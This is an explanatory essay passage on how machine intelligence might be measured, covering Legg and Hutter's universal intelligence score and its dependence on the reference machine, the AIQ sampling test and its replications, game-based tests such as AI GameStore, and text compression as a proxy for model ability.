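A comparison without weights would not depend on the reference machine. Pareto optimality is one such comparison. An agent is Pareto optimal if no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter had proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, but Leike and Hutter prove that every agent is, so the criterion cannot rank them. Given an agent and a supposedly better one, they find a history after which the two act differently. They then define an environment that reproduces this history and afterwards gives full reward forever if the next action is the first agent's, and no reward otherwise. Leike extends the proof to agents that act partly at random, and to the smaller set of environments that always respond.

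Combined with Hibbard's construction, this means that the choice of reference machine can reverse the ranking of any two agents whose expected rewards differ in at least one environment. Each agent does better than the other in some environment, and a tester can build a machine around either environment to put the agent it favours ahead.

Leike adds a case in which even the description of the machine matters. AIXItl, Hutter's computable approximation of AIXI, runs a program only after finding a proof, of limited length, that the program never overstates its own expected reward. Leike's modified machine also searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of arithmetic, and would output an impossible value if it found one. If the axioms are consistent, the machine behaves exactly like the original, but the axioms cannot prove their own consistency, so no program passes the check and AIXItl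 has nothing to run. The score of any fixed agent stays the same because the weights have not changed.

### Choosing a simple machine

The usual reply is that nobody would use such contrived machines. Legg and Hutter suggest limiting the number of states and symbols, and *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) mentions picking the universal machine with the fewest states. A size limit would probably exclude a machine with the rules of chess built in, but it might not exclude a dogmatic one, because "do nothing" is such a short rule. Another proposal is to require that the chosen machine and a trusted one each have a short interpreter for the other. A dogmatic machine could meet that requirement too, and as Leike and Hutter point out, the tester still has to choose the trusted machine.

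In 2010, Müller tried to identify natural machines without first choosing a reference machine. He modeled universal machines as simulating one another at random, with shorter interpreters making a simulation more likely. He then looked for a stable distribution over the machines, but none exists.

Ordinary reference machines also favour different environments. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* gives the example of a machine like the programming language Lisp, which favours environments that lists can describe compactly, while one like Prolog favours environments with logical rules. A developer who wanted a higher score would work on different skills for each machine.

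Legg and Hutter expected the choice among simple machines to make little difference for highly intelligent agents, and natural choices to mostly preserve the ranking of their simple example agents. They may be right, since the factor of 4^c describes the worst case and two natural machines could agree much more closely than it guarantees. Whether they do has to be tested on actual agents, which is one purpose of the sampling test in the next section.

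### Practice before the test

Legg and Hutter also suggested letting agents train on sample environments first, so that they can learn what the reference machine tends to produce. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* says AIXI should then score high on any machine. Leike and Hutter's later theorem casts doubt on that. If practice and test form one long interaction, an AIXI with a dogmatic prior follows the same policy during practice and never collects evidence against the hell environment. The tester would have to choose some of AIXI's actions, although a single deviation from the policy, followed by a reward, would be enough to refute the hell environment.

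Agents that explore more can correct a bad prior themselves. Leike proves this for Thompson sampling, in which an agent draws an environment at random according to its current weights and acts for a while as if that environment were real. Its expected reward approaches the best still attainable, so an agent in a trap it cannot leave may meet this standard while earning nothing.

However, practice doesn't change the weights in the score. If A and B learned to earn the full reward in all three environments, they would tie on every machine, but if their rewards stayed the same, their ranking would still depend on the machine.

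### A machine that resembles the world

A tester could instead give up neutrality and use a machine on which common real situations have short programs. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* considers this the best choice if the machine is complex, and suggests a machine with three-dimensional space and elementary physics as a compromise. Its test uses a very simple machine because realistic ones are much harder to develop.

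Hibbard proposes a more modest remedy, which is to write environments in an ordinary numerical programming language, with fixed memory and both a lower and an upper limit on program length. The lower limit stops a few very short programs from dominating the score. Numbers matter because an agent can recognise that 0.51 is close to 0.50, whereas it can only tell whether two unstructured symbols are the same or different. Short programs that combine arithmetic with conditions tend to respond smoothly to actions over some range, like much of the physical world.

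This reply is the most useful for forecasting, since forecasters care about performance in the actual world. But Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that did not depend on human concerns, and choosing a realistic machine gives up that aim. It also requires estimating how often each kind of task occurs, a choice Goertzel leaves to the tester. A language model trained on human writing could supply one such estimate, an option that comes up again under program length and running time.

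### Letting the environments vote

Samuel Alexander's *Intelligence via ultrafilters* drops numerical weights. Each environment counts as one vote for the agent that earns more reward in it, or for a tie, regardless of the margin. Alexander defends ignoring the margin by noting that multiplying all of an environment's rewards by 10,000 produces an equivalent environment. He considers only deterministic agents and environments.

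The votes then need a counting rule. With finitely many voters, Arrow's impossibility theorem implies that any rule satisfying two mild conditions makes one voter a dictator. Other rules are possible with infinitely many voters, and mathematicians describe them with ultrafilters. An ultrafilter classifies every set of environments as winning or losing. The empty set loses, and exactly one of any set and its complement wins. Any set that contains a winning set also wins, as does the overlap of two winning sets. The ultrafilter is free if no single environment wins alone. In that case no finite set wins either, so the three environments in the example would have no influence.

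These comparisons are transitive, so if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. They also let Alexander prove theorems about teams. For example, suppose A beats A′ and B beats B′. Then an agent that acts as A or as B, depending on whether the first observation is even or odd, beats an agent that chooses between A′ and B′ in the same way. He doubts that anyone will prove comparable theorems about Legg and Hutter's score.

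But nobody can carry out the comparison, because it is impossible to exhibit a free ultrafilter, even though proofs show that they exist. Alexander says that his comparators are "not useful for doing concrete computations". The result also depends on the choice of ultrafilter, much as a score depends on the choice of reference machine. If A wins in all even-numbered environments and B in all odd-numbered ones, some free ultrafilters favour A and others favour B. Alexander regards this as an advantage, because different ultrafilters may measure different types of intelligence.

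One might accept a ranking of two agents only if every free ultrafilter gives the same ranking, which requires one agent to win in all but finitely many environments. If the list contains every computable environment, this never happens for two agents that earn different rewards in some environment, because infinitely many variants of Leike and Hutter's environment favour each agent.

### A score on a named machine

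A forecaster can choose one reference machine, publish it before testing any system, and use it every year. The scores can then be compared across years, and a rise means that newer systems do better on that machine's mixture of environments. Scoring the systems with several machines would show which rankings depend on the choice of machine, although a ranking that holds for five machines could still change with a sixth.

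A consistent series of scores is not enough to set a human-level threshold, because the human score also depends on the reference machine. Suppose B is the median human and A is a new AI system. On the first machine in this section, the AI scores 0.238 and the human 0.213, but on the second the AI reaches only 40% of the human score. Two forecasters could therefore test the same system, make no mistakes, and still disagree about whether it had already crossed the threshold.

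## Estimating the score by sampling environments

Once a tester has chosen a reference machine, they can estimate the infinite sum by sampling programs from the universal prior. A program's weight is its chance of coming up in random coin tosses, so the tester can toss coins, run the resulting programs, and average the agent's rewards. Legg and Joel Veness built a test on this idea in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* and called its result the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ.

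### The AIQ algorithm

Their reference machine runs an extended version of BF, a tiny programming language by Urban Müller with eight one-character instructions. These move a pointer left or right along a row of memory cells, raise or lower the number in the current cell, read an input, write an output, and start or end a loop. Legg and Veness added `%`, which puts a random number in the cell, so that environments can involve chance. The test works as follows:

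1. Draw characters at random until the end-of-program symbol comes up. Draw one extra bit that decides whether to reverse the sign of every reward.
2. Delete code that does nothing, such as `+-`. Discard the program if it never reads an input or never writes an output.
3. In each round, give the program the agent's latest and earlier actions as input and run it. Its first output, rescaled to lie between −100 and 100, is the reward, and the next is the observation. An attempt to write anything more ends the round.
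4. Discard the program if it takes more than 1,000 steps in any round. About 90% of programs stay within the limit.
5. Let the agent interact with the program for a fixed number of rounds and record its average reward.
6. Repeat with new programs and average the results.

One example machine has five symbols, 0 to 4, which correspond to rewards of −100, −50, 0, 50 and 100. The program `,..` reads the agent's latest action and writes it out twice, so action 4 earns 100 and action 0 earns −100. The program `,>+..` also reads the action, but then moves to an empty cell, raises it to 1 and writes that out, so the agent gets −50 in every round, whatever it does.

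If each of the ten symbols (nine instructions and the end symbol) is equally likely, `,..` comes up once in 10,000 draws on average and `,>+..` once in a million. The shorter program therefore gets a hundred times the weight in a plain average of the sampled scores, and the tester never has to calculate a weight. Adding up Legg and Hutter's formula term by term would require K for every weight.

Sampling also counts every program that produces an environment, not only the shortest one. This changes the weights somewhat, although the shortest program still contributes most. It avoids the long search for the shortest program. For the C-test, an earlier test made of letter sequences, establishing the complexity of a single 15-symbol program required running more than two trillion programs. Without that search, an AIQ tester knows the length of one program for each environment but not the environment's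 complexity.

The extra bit gives a randomly acting agent an average score of zero. In `,>+..`, such an agent gets −50 with the normal sign and 50 with the reversed one. The two scores cancel in every environment because the agent acts the same way under both signs. The same is true of any other agent that ignores its rewards, such as one that always chooses action 4. But an agent that learns from its rewards can find action 4 in `,..` and action 0 in its reversed version, and earn nearly 100 in both.

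It also means no agent can score 100. If the test consisted only of these two programs, equally often, a perfect agent would average 100 on the first and 0 on the second, for an AIQ of 50. The highest possible score over all BF programs depends on how many of them ignore the agent. No one has calculated it, so a score of 50 could be mediocre or close to the maximum.

The step limit and the fixed number of rounds remove the other obstacles to computing Υ. The tester discards any program that exceeds the step limit, whether it is slow or would never stop, and total reward no longer needs a limit. The estimate then has ordinary sampling error, so it can be too high or too low, instead of being a lower bound that rises for an unknown time. A large enough sample can show that an agent's AIQ is below 40, for example, but it can't show the same for the agent's Υ, because the limits have changed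 the quantity being measured.

### Reducing the noise

The error of an average shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving the error takes four times as many programs. Legg and Veness used several methods to get more precision from the same computing time. Running the test on many processor cores at once made it about ten times faster.

Another method, stratified sampling, divides the programs into groups by length and by the instruction patterns they contain, then draws more often from the groups where results vary most. Suppose short programs make up 40% of all programs and an agent's results on them have a standard deviation of 15 points, against 40 points on the rest. The best number of tests for each group is proportional to its share times its standard deviation, which is 0.4 × 15 = 6 for short programs and 0.6 × 40 = 24 for the rest, so one test in five should use a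 short program. Each group's average is still weighted by the group's true share of all programs, so the result is unbiased. In one actual run, the sampler reduced the share of programs with at most ten symbols from almost 40% to 20%. Stratification gave roughly a fourfold gain.

Legg and Veness compare two agents by testing both on the same programs, so that neither gets an easier sample. If the results have equal variance and a correlation of 0.9, the variance of the difference is a tenth of what separate samples would give. They also run every program twice, the second time with the sign of its rewards reversed. The random agent's two results nearly cancel, but for agents that learn, the gain was usually less than 1.5-fold, because a good learner does well under both signs.

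### The agents and their ranking

Legg and Veness tested six agents. Random picks every action with equal probability. Freq ignores observations and takes the action with the highest average reward so far, except in a fixed share of trials, when it acts at random. Q(0) is the basic form of Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins published in 1989. It keeps a table of estimated future rewards for each action after each observation. After each round, it moves the relevant estimate towards the reward it received plus the highest estimate for the next action. Q(λ) also updates the estimates for earlier actions, and HLQ(λ) adjusts its own learning rate.

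AIXI considers every computable environment and every possible future. MC-AIXI approximates it by predicting the next observation and reward from a limited number of preceding symbols and simulating a sample of possible futures.

On the machine with five symbols, each test used 10,000 sampled programs, except for MC-AIXI, which needed too much computation. After 100,000 rounds the agents ranked, from lowest to highest, Random, Freq, Q(0), Q(λ), HLQ(λ), MC-AIXI, as Legg and Veness had expected. In shorter episodes all the learning agents scored lower, and the order stayed the same apart from MC-AIXI, which learns slowly. Legg and Veness tried to modify MC-AIXI to do as well in short episodes but failed. An AIQ score is therefore incomplete without the episode length.

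They also varied how much MC-AIXI could compute, in episodes of 50,000 rounds. Simulating more futures consistently raised its score. Letting it predict from more of the past seemed to stop helping at a depth of 8, though the error bars were too wide to be sure.

The last section left open whether natural changes to a reference machine change the ranking of ordinary agents. Legg and Veness tried machines with 2, 10 and 20 symbols, larger observations, rewards and observations in the opposite order, discounted rewards, and a higher step limit. They found no qualitative change, although agents took longer to learn on larger machines. But these are all variants of one machine, and Legg and Veness acknowledged that they had only one data point. A machine modelled on Lisp or Prolog would have been a harder test.

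Legg and Veness also generated 200,000 valid programs to see what the test consists of. A substantial share had 20 symbols or more, because there are so many programs of that length. Programs under five symbols produced dull environments, while many with 30 symbols looked incomprehensible to them. Complex environments therefore matter in AIQ, but not particular ones that people care about. The chess environment, for example, will in practice never appear in a sample of 10,000.

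### Replications

Ondřej Vadinský of the University of Economics in Prague repeated the experiments with new samples of programs. His slides, *Towards an Artificially Intelligent System* (Vadinský, 2016), compare the best score of each agent with the original one:

| Agent | 1,000 rounds | 10,000 rounds | 100,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freq | −0.1 | −0.3 | −1.0 |
| Q(0) | 0.0 | −1.2 | −1.1 |
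| Q(λ) | −0.3 | −0.9 | −1.0 |
| HLQ(λ) | −0.5 | −0.9 | −1.1 |
| MC-AIXI | +3.5 | −0.1 | −4.3 |

The margins of error are about 0.6 or 0.7 points for the first four agents and just under 2 for MC-AIXI. Four agents scored almost the same as before, and the ranking by best score did not change. MC-AIXI's score did not match its earlier one, probably because the original settings were unknown.

Vadinský ran 840 configurations of MC-AIXI to see how much settings matter. With 100,000 rounds, they averaged an AIQ of 47.5. Configurations that planned only one round ahead averaged 39.8, compared with 49.5 for those that planned further. Averages for groups of settings ranged from 26.8 for the worst group to 51.9 for the best. An AIQ reported for MC-AIXI therefore depends on how thoroughly someone searched for good settings, and a low score may only mean that nobody has found them yet.

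In robustness checks, Vadinský confirmed that larger observations made little difference, but most agents' scores fell as the number of symbols rose from 2 to 20, and the ranking changed. MC-AIXI's score fell the most. He suggests that the agents' settings may have been too finely tuned to the five-symbol machine. If so, better tuning might restore the order, but the result shows that even a small change to a reference machine can change the ranking of real agents with the settings people actually use.

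In *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems*, Vadinský (2018) concludes that the AIQ test seems reliable but depends on its reference machine and settings. He adds that it separates agents only slightly, perhaps because its environments aren't complex enough. Some environments don't test the agent at all, because the reward depends purely on chance or the program overwrites the agent's action with a random number. Even so, in his review *An Overview of Approaches Evaluating Intelligence of Artificial Systems* (2018), he judged AIQ the most suitable candidate for a practical test.

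Vadinský and Zeman (2024), in *Towards Evaluating Policy Optimisation Agents Using Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test*, applied the test to agents that learn with neural networks. They compared two neural-network methods, Vanilla Policy Gradient and Proximal Policy Optimisation, with Q-learning. All three reached similar maximum scores with enough training, but their scores differed widely after little training, when the neural-network methods scored lower than Q-learning. Either the three methods are about equally capable generally, or the test distinguishes poorly between high-scoring agents, as it would if no agent could obtain most of the remaining reward.

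Testing a language model in the same way would be slow. Ten thousand programs of 100,000 rounds each require a billion actions, which would take about 32 years at one reply per second. Splitting the work among many copies would take less time but cost just as much, and shorter episodes would penalise slow learners, as they did with MC-AIXI. Generative models do have scores on the AIQ Benchmark from *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026), but that is a different test with the same initials. It imitates parts of the WAIS-IV, an IQ test for adults, and its items include 184 vocabulary questions that favour rare words.

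### A test that adapts to the examinee

In *Measuring universal intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) had proposed a different test, which they called an anytime test, for animals, people and machines of any ability and speed. The tester could stop it at any moment and get an approximate score, which would be more precise the longer the test ran.

*The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone* (Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2012) gives several reasons not to sample environments by the universal prior alone. An environment with a complexity of one bit would make up half of all draws. Removing the repeats would leave something close to a list that starts with the simplest environments and rarely reaches complex ones. Scores on tiny environments are also unstable and depend heavily on the reference machine. Finally, Insa-Cabrera and colleagues doubt that an agent that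 solves everything below 20 bits and nothing above is more intelligent than one that does reasonably well everywhere, which is a new form of the earlier dispute between agents A and B. The strength of the first objection depends on the reference machine. In BF, no single program dominates the sample, because even the shortest useful programs need several symbols.

The anytime test instead starts with simple environments and moves to harder ones, adjusting to the examinee's level, so it spends little time on tasks that are far too easy or far too hard. It uses complexity as a guide to difficulty, but a more complex environment can be easier, because the complicated parts of a long program may affect only places the agent never reaches.

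Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's anytime test also restricts which environments qualify. Rewards lie between −1 and 1, the score is the average reward, and a random agent's expected score must be zero in each environment. AIQ also gives a random agent an expected score of zero, but does so by pairing each program with a version whose rewards are reversed, so it can keep useless programs like `,>+..`. The anytime test excludes these programs because it requires that the agent's actions can always affect its rewards.

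That requirement also rules out Leike and Hutter's hell environments, and with them the dogmatic prior. A mistake in the anytime test can still leave the agent permanently worse off, as long as its later actions still affect its rewards. But the test excludes fatal mistakes, after which nothing the agent does matters, so it can't credit agents for avoiding them.

Unlike Legg and Hutter, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also take speed into account. They offer fixed and anytime forms of their test, each with and without time as a factor. Time is hard to leave out when the examinees include people, because a program can play thousands of rounds while a person reads the first screen.

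### People and Q-learning on the same tasks

The ANYNT project, in which Hernández-Orallo and Dowe took part, then built prototypes of universal intelligence tests. Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues designed an interface for people and compared their results with those of Q-learning in *Comparing humans and AI agents* (2011). According to Javier Insa Cabrera's master's thesis, *Análisis de primeros prototipos de tests de inteligencia universales* (2011), the trials had to establish that Q-learning's results on the tasks were coherent and that the gap between its scores and people's matched the real difference in intelligence.

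The environments had 3, 6 or 9 states. In each state, an action moved the examinee to another state according to a randomly drawn map. Reward and punishment also moved among the states, along a random path that stayed the same throughout. The researchers estimated each environment's complexity by compressing a description of it with gzip, a file-compression program.

People did no better than the basic table-based form of Q-learning. Taken at face value, this result means the test failed by the thesis's own criterion, since few people would accept that a table of numbers is as intelligent as a person.

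Legg and Veness suspect that the environments caused this result. A simple random pattern suits an algorithm better than a person. If a nine-state environment had four actions, for example, Q-learning would need a table of only 36 entries, and it would never forget or mix them up. A person would have to memorise 36 arbitrary moves, and knowing how rooms, tools or other people behave would not help, because the moves follow no familiar rule.

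This explanation is plausible, but Legg and Veness offered it after the fact and did not test it. Small environments could also produce a tie because both examinees soon get most of the available reward, which leaves their scores close even if one is better. An experiment could separate the two explanations by keeping nine states but replacing the random map with a grid on which moving left undoes moving right. People would recognise the layout within a few moves, while Q-learning would still have to fill in its table entry by entry. If people pulled ahead on the grid, random structure was the problem, but if the tie persisted, the tasks were probably too small.

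Even if the explanation is right, it creates a problem for forecasters. Legg and Veness use it to distinguish those environments from their own, but randomly drawn BF programs are not built around things people know either, and the longer ones baffled the test's own inventors. A person who took the AIQ test might well score lower than HLQ(λ). A threshold set at the human score would then date human-level AI to around 2007, when Hutter and Legg published that algorithm. The first attempt to put people on such a scale used the ANYNT tasks, and they scored about the same as Q-learning, which nobody considers generally intelligent. That result would put the date at 1989, the year of Watkins's thesis on Q-learning.

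### Games as a narrower sample

In *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011) proposed that the tester instead sample games written in a special description language. They chose games because they have clear rules and scores, run quickly, and interest people. The paper presents a design and reports no scores.

Two of Schaul and colleagues' ideas address problems in AIQ. First, they measure a game's complexity as the length of its description plus the logarithm of its running time, instead of discarding slow environments at a fixed limit. Each doubling of the running time then adds as much complexity as one extra bit of description and halves the chance of drawing the game. Second, they use the length of the description the tester has, not the shortest possible one, so the tester can calculate it.

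The other idea separates learning from performance. The agent gets a time budget for each game and practises without scoring for as long as it chooses. It then switches, once and irreversibly, to the evaluation phase, where its score is its average over the games it completes. An agent that never switches gets zero. Under this rule the explorer from the first section, with a long enough budget, would score 1.0 against the quick learner's 0.9, because its 80 poor rounds would not count. Averaging also stops an agent from building up a high total by playing very fast and badly. Because the agent decides when practice ends, it gains nothing by hiding its skill at first to make its improvement look larger.

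### AI GameStore

Fifteen years later, a team that included Hernández-Orallo built a test, *AI GameStore*, from games that people already play (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026). The team ultimately wants to sample from all games that people could design for one another and enjoy, weighted by how likely people are to create and spread them. The paper contrasts this with the universal prior, which would put most of its weight on games that nobody would build or want to play. In the terms of the last section, the team replaces a neutral reference machine with one that resembles part of the human world.

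The researchers began with popular games from Apple's App Store, taking the top 100 in each of five categories in 15 countries, and independent games from Steam. They kept games with at least 10,000 reviews and an average rating above 4.5 out of 5. A language model then judged which of these could work as short, scored browser games that need no specialised knowledge, leaving 100. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote a simplified version of each game. Automatic tests caught bugs, and the researchers played each version and requested fixes. Producing a game took about 30 minutes. Players later rated the adapted mechanics 85.6 out of 100 for similarity to the originals, compared with 16.8 for unrelated games.

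For the human comparison, 106 people recruited online each played ten randomly assigned games for two minutes per game, so a typical game had ten or eleven players. Seven models from 2025, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, played every game three times. Because the models respond slowly, the game paused after each second while the model looked at recent screenshots, updated its notes and chose its next actions. With 120 pauses, many models needed at least 20 minutes to complete two minutes of play.

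Ying and colleagues set the median human score in each game to 100. The best model's overall score was 8.5, and the differences among the top six models were not statistically significant. In 30 to 40% of the games, the models scored less than 1% of the human median. In most of the others they scored 10 to 30% of it, and in a few easy games they beat the human median. They did worst in games that required memory, planning or working out unexplained rules. Slow reactions do not seem to account for the gap, because the models did about as badly in puzzles and turn-based games.

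The figure of 8.5 depends on how Ying and colleagues combined the games. They raised every score below 1 to 1, then took the geometric mean by multiplying the scores and taking the hundredth root. Suppose a model scores 25 in 65 games and almost nothing in the other 35. Its geometric mean is 25^0.65, or about 8.1, while its ordinary average is about 16.6. With a minimum of 0.1 instead of 1, the same performance would give a geometric mean of 3.6. A rise from 8 to 16 could therefore come from making some progress in the failed games, from playing the others better, or partly from a different rule for the failures. The finding that the models barely start on a third of the games doesn't depend on the type of average or the minimum score.

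The gap was measured on models from 2025. Newer models may do far better on these games, given GPT-6 Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3, another interactive test with unexplained rules. If they do, the researchers can add more games. Each new game needs its own human median, but getting one from ten or eleven players takes only about 20 minutes of play in total. The researchers also keep 90% of the games private so that developers cannot train on them.

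AI GameStore gives a sampled test a human reference point, and people clearly outperform machines on it, as one would expect of a scale for general ability. But a score of 100 represents only the median player's performance in the first two minutes of a casual game. The current selection leaves out long games, and Ying and colleagues list complex social reasoning and sustained planning among the abilities still to add. An individual person also may not score 100 overall. Someone who matched the median in 90 games and made almost no progress in the other ten would have a geometric mean of about 63. Before using "human level" as a threshold on this scale, a forecaster would therefore have to measure individuals' overall scores as well as the median in each game.

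## Compression as a stand-in for intelligence

A compression test takes much less work to run than a sampled test, in which an agent has to act in thousands of programs or dozens of games. The tester picks a text the agent has never seen, records the probability the agent gave each character before seeing it, and converts those probabilities into a length in bits. A shorter length means the agent found more of the patterns in the text.

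### Why a good predictor is a good compressor

Suppose that messages consist of four symbols, and that a model gives A a probability of 1/2, B 1/4, and C and D 1/8 each. A sender who spends two bits on every symbol needs eight bits for the message ABAC. With the codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111, the same message takes 1 + 2 + 1 + 3 = 7 bits. Each codeword is −log₂ P bits long, where P is the symbol's predicted probability, so a whole message x takes

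L(x) = −Σ log₂ P(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) bits.

The bar means "given" and is needed because a model can revise its predictions after every symbol. If the symbols occur with the predicted frequencies, the average is 1.75 bits per symbol. A model with the probabilities in the wrong order (1/8 for A and B, 1/4 for C, 1/2 for D) would need 2.625 bits, more than the 2 bits needed with no model.

Most probabilities are not powers of one half, so practical systems use arithmetic coding. The sender starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it in proportion to the predictions, so A gets the first half, B the next quarter, and so on. The first symbol of the message selects a part, which the sender divides again for the second symbol. After ABAC the interval runs from 38/128 to 39/128, and the seven bits 0100110 are enough to identify it. The receiver runs the same model, finds which part contains the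 encoded number, and recovers the symbols one by one.

A compressor also makes implicit predictions. If adding an A makes a compressed file one bit longer and adding a C makes it three bits longer, the compressor has in effect treated A as four times more likely than C. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* that L(x) is also the loss that developers minimise when they train a language model. Training a model to predict text is therefore the same as training it to compress text.

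### What a compressor never has to do

AIXI both learns which environment it is in and chooses actions, but a compression test measures only the learning. In the coin game with coins that land heads nine times in ten, a model with the correct probabilities needs 0.76 bits per round to record the number of heads, while a model based on fair coins needs 1.82. But the player earns money by guessing, and an agent that had the correct probabilities but guessed "none" every round instead of "two" would get the best possible compression score and earn hardly any money.

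Compression also doesn't test exploration, because the model sees the next character whatever it predicted. Compression scores are therefore less sensitive to the reference machine, but only because they leave out situations like the dogmatic prior's trap, where a bad prior does the most damage. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) similarly criticizes tests that ask people or programs to continue a sequence, because their environments are passive, whereas an agent normally has to choose actions knowing that they may affect its future.

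A compression score also doesn't account for goals. Each character counts according to how badly the model predicted it, regardless of how much depends on that character. Suppose a mathematical proof of 2,000 characters compresses to 1,200 bits. A model that gives the decisive word a probability of 5% instead of 50% needs only 3.3 more bits, about 0.3% of the total, even though it may have missed the whole argument.

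Finally, the compression test replaces the sum over all environments with a single body of text chosen by the tester. Compressing text about many subjects requires many kinds of knowledge, so the test keeps some of the definition's breadth, but it loses the weighting by simplicity.

### Mahoney's proposal and the Hutter Prize

In 1951 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had people guess the next letter of English prose and estimated from their guesses that the text contained between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter. In 1999 Matt Mahoney proposed text compression as a test for artificial intelligence to replace the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation. A machine that could accurately estimate the probability of every reply could converse as people do. Compression measures the accuracy of those estimates as a number, without human judges.

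In 2006 Hutter turned the idea into a competition, the Hutter Prize, which rewards programs that compress a fixed extract from the English Wikipedia. The extract was 100 million bytes long at first and has been a billion since 2020. The size of an entry includes the decompression program, so contestants gain nothing by storing the text inside it. That size is therefore an upper bound on the extract's Kolmogorov complexity.

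This rule, together with limits on time and memory, excludes large language models. A model with 70 billion 16-bit parameters takes up 140 gigabytes, 140 times the size of the text it would have to compress. Later researchers mostly stopped counting the model's size and guarded against memorised text in other ways.

Shannon's result is a poor human reference point for the compression scale. The upper estimate is more than twice the lower, and both concern guessing letters. A machine could guess letters better than anyone and still be unable to do most people's jobs.

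### Thirty-one models close to a line

Huang and colleagues tested 31 public language models, with 1.3 to 72 billion parameters, to see whether those that compress text better also do better on benchmarks. The compression test used 131 million characters of web pages, 98 million of program code and 101 million of mathematics papers. The researchers chose the most recent text they could, all from 2023, so that the models were unlikely to have seen it in training. Models split text into different units, so the researchers divided each model's total compressed length by the number of characters. They also set the same limit on how much preceding text each model could use.

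They compared the result, in bits per character, with scores on 12 benchmarks in three areas (knowledge and common sense, coding, and mathematics). The correlation between average score and average bits per character was −0.93, where −1 would mean that all models fell exactly on a downward-sloping line. Scores typically differed from the best-fit line by 3.1 percentage points. Within each area the correlation was about −0.95. It was weaker for some individual benchmarks, such as HellaSwag at −0.88, where the models already averaged more than 80% and had little room to differ.

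Twelve of the 31 models specialised in code or mathematics and were evaluated only in that area. The overall figure is therefore based on at most 19 general-purpose models from nine series. Still, these models came from different organisations and used different architectures and training data, whereas earlier studies had mostly compared versions of one model or models from one series.

The correlation between compression and benchmark scores depends on the choice of text. It became much weaker when Huang and colleagues paired mathematics benchmarks with web pages, or knowledge benchmarks with code. For MMLU, a benchmark based largely on exams and textbooks, it strengthened from −0.89 to −0.93 when they replaced web pages with textbooks. Bits per character is therefore a different measure for each kind of text. A forecaster interested in most cognitive work would need text that matches that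 work as closely as textbooks match exams, but much of what people do at work is never written down.

Some models scored higher on benchmarks than their compression predicted. The Qwen models did so in mathematics, and a separate check suggested that their training data had included benchmark questions, so Huang and colleagues left them out of that fit. The DeepSeek-Coder models also scored higher than predicted, on coding benchmarks. The researchers suspect that private, task-specific training data helped these models but could not confirm it. Compression on fresh text may be most useful as a check on benchmark scores that look too good.

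The correlation does not establish that compression produces the other abilities. Developers who train a larger model on more text usually get better compression and higher scores together, so the cost of training might correlate with the benchmarks almost as well. The linear relationship also cannot continue for long, because scores stop at 100% and bits per character cannot fall below the true unpredictability of the text. *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025) questions whether the relationship is linear for code, because code has strict syntax and explicit abstractions such as functions and classes, while earlier work treated it as a branch of natural language.

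### Models that compute before they answer

Huang and colleagues measured only base models, which are trained solely to predict text. They argued that later training specializes a model in answering queries, so it no longer predicts arbitrary text well, and they cited the common belief that a model acquires nearly all its intelligence before that stage. Reasoning models cast doubt on this belief, because their developers train them further to write out long chains of intermediate steps, and their scores depend on how many steps they take.

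Suppose a reasoning model solves 40% of a set of problems when it has to answer immediately and 70% when it can write 10,000 words first. Its code length on a fixed text is the same in both cases, because the tester records each prediction without letting the model reason first. A line that predicts benchmark scores from code length therefore can't match both scores.

*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) tested two models on predicting sequences of digits, each in a base version, a version trained to follow instructions and a reasoning version. On its worst 24-digit sequence, each version of the smaller model needed 5 to 7 bits more than a simple statistical code, and each version of the larger one needed 7 or 8 more. Reasoning training barely changed code length. This evidence is weak, because digit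 sequences are very different from ordinary text and the base versions had gone through a different file conversion, which could have hidden a real difference.

How well a base model compresses text may still predict part of what a reasoning model built from it can do. Huang and colleagues mention early evidence that compression predicts mathematical ability after further training, though only for the LLaMA models. A forecaster could combine the base model's compression with the amount of computation used at answer time, but would have to refit the forecast each time reasoning training improved.

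Another fix would be to let the model reason before each prediction. The compression would remain lossless, because the receiver could repeat the same reasoning. Huang and colleagues found that the correlation levelled off at about 3 million characters of text. That is perhaps 750,000 predictions, so at 1,000 units of reasoning each, the test would take 750 million units, which is a lot of computation but feasible. The test would produce a curve of code length against computation, with no obvious point where the score should be read.

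### Are language models approximate Solomonoff predictors?

A theoretical link would make compression more than a correlate of intelligence. Solomonoff's predictor keeps every program whose output begins with the text seen so far and weights each by the universal prior, which gives an n-bit program a weight of 2^-n. Suppose only two programs fit the text 0101, a 6-bit program that repeats 01 forever and a 9-bit program that prints 0101 and then only ones. Their weights are 1/64 and 1/512, so the predictor gives a probability of 8/9 that the next bit is 0. In general, if M(x) is the total weight of all programs whose output begins with x, the probability that the next bit is 1 is M(x1)/M(x).

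If a computable process with a complexity of K bits generates the data, the squared errors of Solomonoff's predictor have an expected sum of at most about 0.35K, plus a constant, over the entire infinite sequence. For a 100-bit process, this bound is about 35 plus the constant, so the errors must eventually become tiny. If language models approximated this predictor, those with lower code lengths would be closer to the part of AIXI that does induction.

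One way to build such an approximation is to choose suitable training data. In 2024, Grau-Moya and colleagues trained neural networks on sequences generated by universal Turing machines. If random programs produce the training sequences, a network that fits their distribution perfectly must make the same predictions as the weighted mixture of those programs. As Zenil and colleagues observe, the simplicity weighting then comes from the data rather than the training method.

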